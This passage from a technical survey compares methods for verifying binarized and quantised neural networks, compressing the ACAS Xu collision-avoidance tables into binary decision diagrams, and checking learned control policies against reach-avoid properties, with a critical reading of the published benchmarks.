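In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard presented EEV, a system whose solver, MiniSatCS, works with cardinality constraints directly. For each neuron, the solver keeps a running count of the literals already fixed as true or false. Suppose the small neuron is fixed as not firing and A is 1. A second true literal would make the neuron fire, so the solver sets B to 0 and C to 1. If instead A is 1 and C is 0, it sets the neuron to fire. Handling the constraints directly made verification more than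 a hundred times faster than with an unmodified solver.

### Training networks for the solver

Much of EEV's speed comes from how Jia and Rinard trained the networks. They allowed weights of 0 as well as +1 and −1, so each neuron could ignore some of its inputs. An earlier method set a weight to 0 whenever its trained value was small. That method removed most of the weights in the large fully connected layer but left fairly dense convolutional layers, which reuse each weight at many positions in the image.

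Their own method, BinMask, gives every weight a second trainable number that decides whether to keep it. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, the earlier method removed 16% of the first layer's weights, while BinMask removed 91%, leaving about 23 of 256, or fewer than two per filter. The two methods removed similar shares of the whole network's weights (81% and 84%) and reached similar test accuracy (97.59% and 97.35%), but the average solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds.

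For larger networks, they also added a penalty on high bounds. EEV writes a neuron as "at most b literals are true", and a low b lets the solver determine the output once only a few literals are true. The table shows the effect on a larger MNIST network when every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by up to 0.3. The times are averages over 40 images with a one-hour limit, so the first average is an underestimate.

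| Strength of the penalty | Average bound | Average solving time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 148.3 | 2,443 s | 98.88% |
| 0.00001 | 4.3 | 33 s | 97.37% |
| 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.009 s | 96.97% |
| 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 96.26% |

Accuracy dropped much more on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. There the weakest penalty cut the average solving time from 206 seconds to 0.01, but accuracy fell from 53.91% to 40.80%.

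Low bounds should help diagrams too, since they lower the limit on the number of nodes.

The solver also exposed a weakness in the usual way of training robust networks, which is to attack the network during training so that it learns to resist. The attack follows the network's gradients, but a BNN's step functions have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so training has to use a substitute. With the usual substitute, one CIFAR-10 network classified 22.79% of the test images correctly under attack, but the solver could verify only 11.13% because the attack missed many counterexamples. After Jia and Rinard changed the substitute and trained on counterexamples from the solver, the two figures were 26.41% and 22.55%.

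### Network sizes compared

EEV's larger architecture has four convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. For an MNIST image, it has about 48,000 hidden neurons if each filter is counted once per position. The networks that Zhang and colleagues compiled in 2021 had at most 200 hidden neurons.

The table compares EEV with earlier results by Xiao and colleagues, who used an exact verifier on conventional networks of the same architecture. Verified accuracy is the share of test images for which the network correctly classifies both the image and every permitted variation of it.

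| Task and largest change per pixel | EEV: verified accuracy | EEV: average time | Conventional network: verified accuracy | Conventional network: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.68% | 0.11 s | 95.6% | 157 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.59% | 0.12 s | 59.6% | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 30.49% | 0.18 s | 41.4% | 366 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 22.55% | 0.18 s | 19.8% | 422 s |

EEV finished every case. In the second row, the conventional verifier timed out on 24.1% of the images, which lowered its verified accuracy.

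These regions are also far too large to enumerate. For this kind of robustness training, Jia and Rinard suggest rounding pixels to steps of twice the permitted change, which leaves at most two possible values per pixel. Even if only 100 pixels can take both values, the region contains 2^100 images.

For yes-or-no questions about robustness, SAT solvers have handled much larger networks and regions than diagrams have. The comparison is somewhat unfair to diagrams because EEV's networks were sparse by design, unlike BDD4BNN's, and because BDD4BNN returned exact counts for every class rather than only a yes or no.

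A solver can also easily answer questions about several networks at once. Jia and Rinard checked a pair of MNIST networks that rejects an image unless both give the same label. An attack succeeds only if one image makes both networks give the same wrong label. The formula contains the clauses of both networks, and solving it took 0.003 seconds on average. A successful attack existed in 17.21% of cases, compared with 22.41% for the better network alone. A diagram for this question would have to combine the diagrams of both networks, and its size could approach the product of their sizes.

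### Approximate counting

Baluta and colleagues built NPAQ to count counterexamples. It translates a BNN into clauses and passes them to an approximate model counter. The counter adds random constraints of the form "an odd number of these variables are 1", each of which removes about half the remaining solutions. When few enough are left, it lists them and multiplies their number by 2 for each constraint added. If 40 solutions remain after ten constraints, the estimate is 40 × 2^10, or 40,960.

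The auxiliary variables added in translation can cause the same input to be counted twice. For example, one encoding of "x1 and x3 are both true" has two satisfying assignments for the single input it describes, because an auxiliary variable can take either value. NPAQ therefore counts only distinct assignments to the original variables.

With its default settings, NPAQ gives an estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80% probability. Baluta and colleagues tested it on 1,056 formulas for networks with one to three hidden layers of up to 200 neurons, and it solved 97.1% of them within 24 hours each.

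Most of these formulas did not need such a method. Of the total, 960 concern robustness on images of 10 by 10 pixels with at most five changed pixels, so even the largest region, with about 75 million images, takes little more than a minute to enumerate. Sampling would often be enough too, because the average share of misclassified images in the main experiment ranged from 10% to 39%, and 10,000 random images usually give an estimate of such a share to within one percentage point.

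NPAQ's fairness results are more impressive. One network with hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons predicted from 66 binary features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Baluta and colleagues used NPAQ to estimate how many combinations of the other features would let a change of gender alone raise the prediction above $50,000. It found about 1.6 × 10^18 in 16 minutes. Tightening the error factor to 1.1 gave about 1.5 × 10^18 but took 3.2 hours. Enumeration is impossible at this scale, and BDD4BNN failed to compile a network with 64 inputs and only ten hidden neurons over its full input space, so an approximate count may be the only one available for this kind of question.

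### NPAQ against BDD4BNN

Zhang and colleagues compared BDD4BNN with NPAQ on 120 instances, covering four networks, ten images and radii of 2, 3 and 4. BDD4BNN solved all of them, while NPAQ timed out on five. BDD4BNN's average speedup for each combination of network and radius ranged from 5 to 1,340 times. The speedup was smallest for the networks with 100 first-layer neurons at radius 4, where the diagrams took a lot of computation to build.

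Of NPAQ's 115 estimates, 89 (77%) were within the promised factor of 1.8, 19 were too high, and seven were too low. If each estimate had exactly the promised 80% chance of being close enough, one would expect 92 successes, so the shortfall of three could easily be chance.

Three of the four networks had 100 inputs, and on the 90 instances from those networks, enumeration would have been faster than both NPAQ and BDD4BNN. The comparison is most informative for the 784-input network at radii 3 and 4, where BDD4BNN needed about six seconds and NPAQ needed more than an hour.

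### Native constraints for counting

Since 2021, researchers have applied the idea behind MiniSatCS to model counters. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a solver that directly handles both cardinality constraints and the random odd-number constraints, and built an approximate counter on top of it. They tested both on the 960 robustness formulas from Baluta and colleagues.

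The results show how much harder counting is. The solver decided whether a counterexample exists in all 960 cases, in about one second on average and never more than 75. Given 5,000 seconds per formula, the counter finished 868. The other counters did worse:

| Counter | Type of answer | Formulas counted, of 960 |
|---|---|---|
| New counter with native constraints | Approximate | 868 |
| ApproxMC-PB, which reads weighted sums | Approximate | 816 |
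| ApproxMC, which reads clauses | Approximate | 770 |
| Ganak, which reads clauses | Exact | 424 |
| PBCount, which uses decision diagrams | Exact | 0 |

PBCount, from *Engineering an Exact Pseudo-Boolean Model Counter* (2023), uses algebraic decision diagrams to count the solutions of weighted-sum constraints. PBCount's failure is little evidence against BDD4BNN, which had already succeeded on networks that general-purpose compilers could not handle.

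Yang and colleagues did not run BDD4BNN, so their results do not test the 2021 ranking. The 2021 timings allow a rough guess at how many formulas BDD4BNN would finish. At radius 5, it took far longer than the new limit on both networks with 100 first-layer neurons. If it failed on all radius-5 formulas for those networks and for a network with 200 first-layer neurons, it would finish about 870 of the 960. If it also failed on the wider network's radius-4 formulas, it would finish about 840. The two methods might therefore solve about the same number, though BDD4BNN would give exact counts and the new counter approximate ones.

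Enumeration would be faster than both on this benchmark. The 960 regions together contain about 9.5 billion images, which one core could check in just over two and a half hours at a million per second. The new counter appears to have spent about 45 hours on the 868 formulas it finished, judging by the published averages. The benchmark can show which counter is faster, but not whether a counter or a diagram is useful where enumeration fails. The fairness formulas would be a better test of that.

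### What a checker can confirm

An exact method can still give a wrong answer if its implementation has a bug. If a solver finds a counterexample, we can check it by running the network on that input. When it reports that none exists, a modern solver can write a proof, a list of clauses ending in a contradiction, in which each clause follows from earlier ones by simple steps. A separate, much simpler program can then check the proof.

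Ordinary proof formats allow only clauses, so Yang and colleagues added a proof step for neurons. Suppose the proof has established that the neuron with inputs A, B and not-C does not fire, and its next step is "A is 0 or B is 0". To check this step, the checker assumes that A and B are both 1. It then counts two true literals, which is enough to make the neuron fire. This contradicts what the proof has established, so the checker accepts the step. Yang and colleagues formally verified the checker down to its machine code.

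Of the 960 formulas, 125 have no counterexample. The new solver proved all 125, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs within the 500-second limit. CaDiCaL, a leading solver for clauses, managed 77 with its own checker. RoundingSat, which works directly with weighted sums, solved 123, but its checker confirmed only 67 in time.

Yang and colleagues found a bug in the solver during development when they ran benchmarks through the proof checker. The solver sometimes reverses the literals of a constraint, and the bug left part of its bookkeeping unchanged when it did so.

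They also certified approximate counts. Each certificate lists the solutions that remained after the random constraints were added, with proofs that there were no others. The checker confirmed 827 of the 960 counts, compared with 41 for the older clause-based method, whose certificates had to record the values of a very large number of auxiliary variables. A certified count is still an estimate, with up to a 20% chance of falling outside the promised range, because certification does not remove the randomness.

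Exact results from diagrams would benefit from similar checks. For the 100:100:50:10 network at radius 4, Zhang and colleagues report that 97% of the images in the ball were misclassified on average. Their search for safe distances found that at most 3% were misclassified for four of the same ten images, so the average cannot be 97%. NPAQ's estimate was 32%. Readers cannot tell whether the error is only in the table.

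Some properties of a finished diagram are easy to check. One can run the network on any input the diagram classifies, repeat the count, and confirm that the diagrams for the ten classes do not overlap and together fill the region. A wrong diagram could pass all these tests, so one can also use a SAT solver to search for an input that the diagram assigns to a class and the network does not. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the proof certifies the diagram. Shih, Darwiche and Choi used queries of this kind while learning their diagrams. The formula for checking a finished diagram needs roughly one variable per diagram node, which is reasonable for 3,000 nodes but probably not for 170 million.

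Another option is to log the construction. Diagram operations process one pair of nodes at a time, so a checker could confirm each step. But the log would cover every intermediate diagram, including the largest.

Neither kind of proof shows that the formula describes the deployed network. If an error in translating the weights changes a threshold from 12 to 13, the checker will still accept the proof, even though it is about the wrong network.

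### More bits and continuous inputs

Most deployed quantised networks use several bits per number. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) proved that verifying them can be PSPACE-hard, which most researchers believe is harder than NP. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) says that this result has been widely misunderstood. It proves that the problem is only NP-complete for a network that is already quantised, the same as for conventional networks.

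The harder case requires two unusual conditions. The property must be able to refer to individual output bits, and the bit width must be a separate part of the problem, written as an ordinary number, so that a short description can specify an enormous width. The proof by Henzinger and colleagues uses numbers with 2^k bits, so that one number can hold a complete truth table for k variables. With k = 40, each number would have about a trillion bits. At widths such as 8 or 32 bits, this source of difficulty disappears. Alsmann and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete when the properties are linear inequalities, even if the width is a separate number.

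In practice, more bits still make verification slower. Henzinger and colleagues tested a 6-bit network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and ten outputs. They used an SMT solver, which accepts arithmetic on binary numbers and can translate it into clauses. Before running it, they computed the range of values each neuron could take in the region and removed cases that could not occur. When every pixel could change by one step, the solver finished all 99 test images. At four steps it finished 54 of 97, while the best earlier method finished one. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that diagram-based methods for quantised networks could handle only BNNs. A 6-bit neuron would need a separate diagram for each output bit, or one diagram with up to 64 end nodes.

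Continuous inputs need a different kind of set. *Verifying Binary Neural Networks on Continuous Input Space using Star Reachability* (Ivashchenko, Choi and colleagues, 2023) represents regions as star sets. Each star set has a centre, several directions and linear limits on how far one may move along them. If a neuron's sum can be positive or negative within a star, the exact method splits the star in two, so a layer of n neurons can turn one star into 2^n. A faster version keeps a single star and lets the neuron's output take any value from −1 to 1, which may cause false alarms.

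On a network with 220 neurons, the exact version was up to 3,600 times faster than Marabou, an established verifier that also accepts continuous inputs, but slower than EEV, which rounds its inputs. Ivashchenko and colleagues object that rounding leaves out infinitely many inputs and can make a network less accurate, especially in control tasks. The objection about missing inputs does not apply to EEV, because the network it verifies also rounds its inputs when it runs.

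## An operational controller stored as a diagram

ACAS Xu also rounds its inputs, because its standard form is a set of lookup tables. The tables are too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained networks to approximate them. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, stored the tables as BDDs instead. Their diagrams give the same advisory as the tables in every state, which shows that BDDs can exactly reproduce the decisions of a controller designed for real aircraft.

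### From tables to diagrams

The controller has five tables, one for each possible previous advisory. Each table covers 10 values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, 41 distances, 39 values for each of two angles, and 12 speeds for each aircraft, for a total of 89.8 million states. For every state, the table holds the expected cost of each advisory, which an optimisation program computed in advance. The controller rounds the measured state to the nearest entry and issues the advisory with the lowest cost. For each state, the diagrams store only that advisory.

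Boniol and colleagues numbered the values of each quantity and wrote the numbers in bits, using six for the distance and each angle and four for each other quantity, so a state takes 30 bits. They used a Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers differ in exactly one bit. In ordinary binary, going from 31 (011111) to 32 (100000) changes all six bits, and a diagram of the set {31, 32} needs 11 nodes. In Gray code the two numbers are 010000 and 110000, so the diagram can ignore the first bit and needs only five nodes. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so such merging should happen often. But a simple threshold such as "at least 20" takes at most six nodes in either code if the leading bit comes first. Boniol and colleagues did not build the diagrams in ordinary binary for comparison, so the saving is unknown.

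Their program turns each state into an AND of 30 literals, then takes the OR of all states with the same advisory. This produces one diagram per policy region, the set of states in which the policy chooses a given action. The program then checks that the regions form a partition, meaning that no two overlap and together they cover every state. The coverage check has to exclude unused bit patterns, because 30 bits allow 12 times as many patterns as there are states. Finally, the program drops the largest region, since any state outside the other four must belong to it, and joins those four into one diagram with two extra variables at the top that select a region.

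The first variable order listed the quantities one after another. For the table that applies after a strong right turn, this gave 902,180 nodes, and automatic reordering cut this to 483,638. The new order begins with the two leading bits of the distance, both angles and both speeds. Reordering again changed almost nothing, which Boniol and colleagues take as a sign that the order is close to the best. But reordering by sifting can also stop before it finds the best order.

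This order may explain why the tables compress. The leading bits divide the encounters into large blocks. If all the states in a block share an advisory, the diagram needs no further tests. It tests the finer bits only in blocks that contain a boundary between advisories. Doubling the number of distances and angles would give eight times as many states but, if the boundaries are smooth, only about four times as many boundary blocks. Diagrams should therefore compress finer grids even better, though Boniol and colleagues tested only the existing grid.

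### How much the diagrams save

Each table takes 944 MB, and each compiled diagram takes 1.8 to 2.8 MB, which is 340 to 520 times less. Much of this saving comes from storing only the advisories and leaving out the costs. A plain list of the same advisories, at three bits per state, would take about 34 MB, which is 12 to 19 times the size of a diagram.

Because the diagrams omit the costs, they work only for a single intruder. When there are several, the controller combines the costs for all of them before it chooses. Boniol and colleagues estimate that adding the lowest cost would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes two other uses of the costs: the controller averages them over several possible states when its sensors are uncertain, and it adjusts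 them in operation, for example to keep a strong turn from ending too early. The diagrams give the exact choice for a single grid state, but they cannot reproduce these calculations.

The diagrams fit on small computers that cannot hold the tables. On four embedded boards, a diagram query took 3 to 7 microseconds on average, compared with 72 to 514 for the networks. On a programmable chip, no diagram query took more than 2.2 microseconds. The network timings may be unreliable, because the fastest reported run on a desktop computer took 9 nanoseconds, which is too short for a network with about 13,000 weights.

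### Checking the same properties on networks and tables

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defined ten properties for the 45 networks that approximate the tables. Its solver covers continuous inputs but can be slow, and one property took 50 hours on a single network. Boniol and colleagues used the diagrams to test whether any state in the tables violates the same properties.

| Property | Networks | Tables |
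|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Held on 41, unfinished on 4 | Fails after clear of conflict, strong left and strong right |
| 2. Same intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the highest cost | Held on 1, failed on 35 | Fails after clear of conflict, strong left and strong right |
| 3. Intruder just ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | Held on 42 | Holds |
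| 4. Intruder just ahead, flying away at a lower speed: not "clear of conflict" | Held on 42 | Holds |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | Held on 1 | Fails after weak right and strong right |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | Held on 1 | Holds |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Unfinished on 1 | Fails after weak left and weak right |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | Failed on 1 | Holds |
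| 9. Nearby intruder after weak right: strong left | Held on 1 | Holds |
| 10. Distant intruder: clear of conflict | Held on 1 | Holds |

Boniol and colleagues looked up every counterexample in the original tables and found the same violation there, so the tables break some of these rules. They also conclude that several properties proved for the networks are false for the tables, but the results above do not support this. Property 2 had already failed on 35 of 36 networks, and the check of property 7 never finished. Katz and colleagues proved property 5 only for a network that applies after "clear of conflict", and the corresponding table satisfies it too. The only other candidate is property 1, which, like property 2, concerns costs. The diagrams do not contain costs, so Boniol and colleagues must have checked some other condition, and they do not say which.

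The table and the network differ most clearly on property 8. The table satisfies it, but Katz and colleagues found an input on which the network violates it and its output differs from the table's.

A check on the tables also covers less than a check on a network. Four of the properties restrict the intruder's heading to a range of about half a degree or less, while the grid's angles are more than nine degrees apart on average, so each range probably contains only one grid value. Katz and colleagues covered every real number in the range. A measured state just inside a range may also round to a grid state just outside it, which the check does not cover. All ten properties concern a single advisory, so they cannot rule out a collision several advisories later, which Bak and Tran found can happen with the networks.

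Boniol and colleagues added an eleventh property that compares two inputs. If an intruder at least 8,500 feet behind is flying in nearly the same direction, and no faster than the ownship, the controller should advise "clear of conflict". All five tables satisfy this property. The solver by Katz and colleagues accepts any linear condition on the inputs, including this speed comparison, but many network verifiers accept only a separate range for each input. Those ranges form a box, and the comparison cuts diagonally through it, so these verifiers would have to cover the part that satisfies the comparison with many smaller boxes. In a diagram, the comparison is one more condition to join with AND. Diagrams have a greater advantage with non-linear conditions, such as a limit on how close the aircraft would come if both kept flying straight, because a program can evaluate any formula on a grid.

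### How closely the networks follow the tables

Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the 45 networks, one for each previous advisory, with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the table advises "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it advises a turn. This weakness is hard to see in the overall accuracy because most states need no turn.

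Some of the disagreement may come from changes in the tables. Julian and colleagues, who developed the networks, used an earlier version with 120 million states in all, compared with 449 million in 2026. They report that a single large network kept 90% to 94% of the turning advisories in the earlier version, but they do not give this figure for the 45 smaller networks that replaced it.

A controller that disagrees with the tables is not necessarily less safe. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final set of small networks had a near-collision rate of 0.0145%, compared with 0.0147% for the tables, although the networks reversed the direction of a turn more often. Julian and colleagues suggest that a network can do better between grid points because its output changes smoothly. An exact diagram has the same weaknesses as the tables, including any that come from rounding.

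### Was enumeration out of reach?

Boniol and colleagues' own work shows that checking the tables directly is feasible, although they call it "computationally prohibitive". Their program had to read every entry to build the diagrams, and they later tested the compiled code on every entry. At a million states per second, one pass takes 90 seconds for a table and seven and a half minutes for all five. Even at the 123 microseconds they measured for each random table lookup, a pass over one table would take about three hours.

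The states still had to be enumerated, and the diagrams stored the result in a form that takes little memory and can be used for further checks. The diagram for the table used after a strong right turn has one node for every 186 states, so a new check can usually process whole blocks of states at once. Boniol and colleagues do not report how long the construction or their property checks took, so the time saved per query is unknown.

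The diagrams also represent tables, not a network. Running an ACAS Xu network on all 89.8 million grid states and merging the results would give a diagram of the network too, but this works only because the grid is small enough to enumerate.

### Diagrams and decision trees

ACAS Xu has only five advisories and fairly smooth regions, but other controllers can be much harder to compress. Synthesis programs construct controllers from a model of a system and a list of requirements. Their output is usually a huge table that lists the permitted actions for each state, often several per state. A common way to shrink the table is to convert it to a decision tree, which tests whole quantities, such as "is the distance at most 20?", instead of single bits.

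*dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) compared decision trees and BDDs on ten controllers. For a truck with a trailer, the BDD had 10,574 nodes and a standard tree had 338,389. For an aircraft controller with 2.1 million states, the BDD had 769,098 nodes and the tree had 913,857, so neither compressed it much. On two other controllers, the BDD program did not finish within three hours, while the trees had only 271 and 12,573 nodes. The follow-up paper, *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021), explains that compression fails when there are so many actions that few states can be grouped together.

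*Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff et al., 2025) reports a larger comparison on 25 controllers. Its bit-level diagrams are ADDs because their end nodes hold sets of actions. The table gives the number of decision nodes for seven of the controllers.

| Controller | States | Bit-level diagram | Decision tree | Predicate decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
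| Heating for ten rooms | 26,244 | 1,102 | 8,648 | 344 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 2,115 | 493 | 476 |
| Traffic | 16,639,662 | 4,522 | 6,286 | 2,350 |
| cdrive | 1,921 | 6,151 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Elevators | 14,742 | 6,790 | 8,163 | 5,555 |
| echoring | 104,892 | 48,765 | 934 | 970 |
| pnueli-zuck | 303,427 | 59,217 | 85,685 | 72,192 |

The trees were smaller than the bit-level diagrams on 20 of the 25 controllers. Chakraborty and colleagues give three reasons. A tree can test "temperature at most 19" in one node, while a diagram may need to test five or more bits. A tree can also order its tests differently on each branch. And a tree has to be correct only for the states in the table, whereas a BDD also represents some answer for every unused bit pattern. On cdrive, the bit-level diagram had three times as many nodes as there are states. Diagrams are smaller when the same decisions recur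 in many places, because a diagram can store them once while a tree has to repeat the subtree.

A predicate decision diagram combines a decision tree with a binary decision diagram. The program first learns a tree, then treats each distinct question in it as a Boolean variable and builds a reduced diagram over those variables. This can create impossible paths, such as one on which the temperature is at most 19 but not at most 20. The program reorders the questions, removes the impossible paths, and then simplifies the diagram by allowing any answer for states outside the table. The intermediate diagrams can be large. For pnueli-zuck, the first had 1.3 million nodes, reordering reduced it to 496,033, and removing impossible paths left 73,139.

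The predicate diagrams were smaller than the bit-level ones on 23 controllers. Compared with the trees, they were smaller on eight, equal on eight and larger on nine. Their average advantage over the trees was 16%, but only about 4% without the heating controller. The comparison with the bit-level diagrams slightly favors the predicate diagrams, because Chakraborty and colleagues used the freedom in unused states to simplify only the predicate diagrams. The same simplification works on ordinary BDDs, and Boniol and colleagues propose using it to fit the costs into the ACAS Xu diagrams.

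Choosing better questions can shrink a controller more than changing the type of diagram. For cruise control, the 2021 paper by Ashok and colleagues reports 1,448 nodes for a BDD and 987 for an ordinary decision tree. A tree with questions derived from the equations of motion represented every permitted action in 11 nodes.

Dropping some of the permitted actions can shrink a controller further. If the heating controller may keep any one safe action in each state, it needs only three decisions, based on the temperatures of two rooms. The cruise controller also shrinks to three nodes, but then the car only slows down until it reaches its minimum speed, which is safe but not very useful. This method doesn't apply when verifying an existing network or table, because the action in each state is already fixed.

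Verification depends on more than the controller's size, because a program also has to combine the controller with a property or a model of the environment. BDDs make it easy to do this and to check whether two policies are the same, whereas two quite different trees can represent the same policy. Predicate diagrams allow the usual BDD operations, but each operation may create new impossible paths. A program has to remove these before concluding that a path to 1 is a real counterexample.

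## Policies checked in closed loop with their environment

For a closed-loop check, the controller's diagram, the reachable set, and every intermediate set built while computing it must fit in memory. Any of these sets can be large even when the policy is small. Schubert and Höller (2026), in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, completed such checks with BDDs for learned policies made of decision trees.

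### Reach-avoid properties

In a small example, a delivery cart has a position p and a battery level b, both whole numbers from 0 to 3. It can charge or move. Charging raises b by 1 and is possible while b is at most 2. Moving lowers b by 1 and either advances the cart by one position or, if the wheels slip, leaves it where it is. The cart can move only if b is at least 1 and p is at most 2. It starts at position 1 with a battery level of 1, 2 or 3, and its goal is position 3. A state is unsafe if b is 0 and p is at most 2, meaning the battery is empty and the cart has not reached its goal.

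A reach-avoid property consists of three such conditions, one each for the initial, unsafe and goal states. A policy violates the property if some path leads from an initial state to an unsafe state without first passing through a goal state.

Despite the name, the property does not require the policy to reach the goal. A cart that charges and slips forever satisfies it. So does a policy that selects an impossible action, because the run then stops. A proof of safety therefore needs to be paired with a separate test of whether the policy is useful.

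### A search restricted to the policy

Schubert and Höller describe the environment with operators. Each operator has a condition under which it applies, a rule for updating the variables, and the name of the action it belongs to. The model represents chance or an unpredictable environment by allowing several operators to belong to one action. The cart has three operators, one each for charging, moving successfully and slipping.

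In the usual binary encoding, the cart's state takes four bits. The program builds one transition relation per operator, over the current values p and b and the next values p′ and b′. For a successful move, this is the BDD of

(p ≤ 2) ∧ (b ≥ 1) ∧ (p′ = p + 1) ∧ (b′ = b − 1).

The policy does not appear in these relations. It enters through its policy regions, the sets of states in which it chooses each action. The search keeps a frontier, initially the set of initial states, and repeats four steps:

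1. If the frontier contains an unsafe state, stop and report a violation.
2. Remove the goal states from the frontier.
3. For each action, intersect the frontier with that action's policy region, then compute the image under each of the action's operators.
4. Take the union of these images as the new frontier.

If the search reaches a fixpoint without finding an unsafe state, the policy is safe. As printed, the algorithm stops only when two consecutive frontiers are equal, so it would run forever on a policy that alternates between two states. Storing every state reached and stopping when no new ones appear avoids this.

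This is breadth-first search. Saturation would probably help little here, because the policy's choice can depend on the entire state, which makes the operators non-local.

### Two ways to build the policy regions

Schubert and Höller avoid running the policy on every state, which would be explicit enumeration again, by computing the policy regions from the structure of their policies. These policies are additive tree ensembles. Each internal node of a tree compares one state variable with a constant, and each leaf gives every action a score. The policy adds up the scores from all the trees and chooses the action with the highest total.

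Suppose the cart's policy has two trees. The first gives 3 points to charging if b is below 2, and otherwise 2 points to moving. The second gives 1 point to charging if p is below 2, and otherwise 4 points to moving.

| Battery | Position | Score for moving | Score for charging | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 4 | charge |
| 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 | 3 | move |
| 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 1 | move |
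| 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 6 | 0 | move |

One construction divides the state space into boxes, each of which restricts every variable to an interval. It starts with a single box for the whole space and splits it at the tests in the trees. When a box reaches a leaf in every tree, the program adds up the scores and assigns the box to the winning action's region. The program skips splits that would create an empty box. This matters because 30 trees with 2^15 leaves each have 2^450 combinations of leaves, nearly all of which are contradictory.

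The program can often stop before it reaches all the leaves. In the half of the cart's state space where b is at least 2, moving leads by 2 points after the first tree. The second tree can improve charging relative to moving by at most 1, so the program can choose moving throughout this half without splitting it further. In the other half, charging leads by 3, but moving could still gain 4, so the program has to split at the second tree's test. This gives three boxes in total instead of four. Schubert and Höller call this rule the "uncatchable leader". They also tried a simpler rule, in which the program computes the lowest and highest total each action can still reach and stops when one action's lowest total is at least as high as every other action's highest.

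The other construction turns each tree into an ADD whose end nodes hold a score for every action. The program adds these diagrams together, replaces each total with the winning action, and extracts one BDD per action. The BDD for the cart's charging region needs only two nodes, which test whether the leading bits of p and b are both 0.

The box method never stores the totals, but the ADD does until the program replaces them, so the ADD must separate states with different scores even if the action is the same. The cart has four totals for two actions. A large ensemble with real-valued scores can have a different total in almost every box, so the intermediate ADD can be far larger than the final regions.

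(CUDD, the diagram library that Schubert and Höller used, allows only single numbers at the end nodes. One version of their program therefore builds a separate ADD for each action. The other stores an index number at each end node and keeps the actual scores in a table.)

### One iteration, and why it need not use the whole policy

The search looks up the policy only for states in the current frontier, so at every iteration the incremental version of the ADD method simplifies each tree's diagram before adding the diagrams together. It uses an operation called constrain, which may change a diagram's values outside a given set, here the current frontier, if that makes the diagram smaller.

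In the cart's initial states, p is always 1. The second tree gives the same scores in all of them, so its diagram shrinks to a single terminal node. On this frontier, the policy reduces to one test of the leading bit of b.

With states written as (p, b), the frontier is {(1,1), (1,2), (1,3)}. It contains no unsafe states and no goal states. The policy charges in (1,1) and moves in the other two. Charging leads to (1,2). Successful moves lead to (2,1) and (2,2), and slips lead to (1,1) and (1,2). The union of these successors is the new frontier, {(1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (2,2)}, which is still safe.

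At the next iteration the second tree matters again, because p now takes two values. In (2,1) the policy chooses to move, by 4 points to 3. If the wheels slip, the cart ends up in (2,0) with an empty battery, one position short of its goal. The program finds this state in the next frontier and can reconstruct a path to it, in which the cart starts with two units of charge, moves, then tries to move again and slips. A check of single decisions would have missed the problem unless someone had thought to forbid moving on the last unit of charge.

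### Predicate abstraction, the main alternative

Predicate abstraction groups states by which chosen conditions, called predicates, they satisfy, then searches the smaller system of groups instead of representing exact sets of states. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, adapted the method to learned policies by including a step between two groups only if the policy would take it from at least one actual state in the first group.

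If we repair the cart's policy by lowering the second tree's "move" score from 4 to 2, the cart always charges when b is below 2. The single predicate "b is at least 1" divides the states into two groups. Ordinary predicate abstraction ignores the policy, so it includes a step into the group with an empty battery, because a cart with one unit of charge could move. Policy predicate abstraction also checks whether the policy moves in such a state. The policy charges instead, so the cart never enters the empty-battery group, and two abstract states are enough to prove the policy safe.

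For a neural policy, an SMT solver decides each of these questions using a formula that contains one copy of the network, whereas bounded model checking needs a copy for every step of a path. In tests by Vinzent and colleagues, bounded model checking covered paths of at most 12 steps on the small Racetrack domain and at most 7 on the others within the 12-hour limit.

A practical weakness of the 2022 version was that a person had to choose the predicates. If there were too few, each group covered a large region of the network's inputs and the solver took a long time to answer each query, but if there were too many, the number of groups exploded. With an intermediate number, the method could be faster than ordinary predicate abstraction, because a fixed policy reaches fewer states.

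Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated the choice of predicates in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Their program starts without predicates and searches for an unsafe path through the groups. Such a path may be spurious, because it can enter a group at one state and leave it from another. The program therefore looks for a sequence of actual states that follows the same operators and checks the policy's choice at each state. If the policy chooses a different operator at some state, the program adds predicates that separate that state from one in the same group where the policy chooses the required operator. The researchers proved that this process always ends with either a proof of safety or a real unsafe path.

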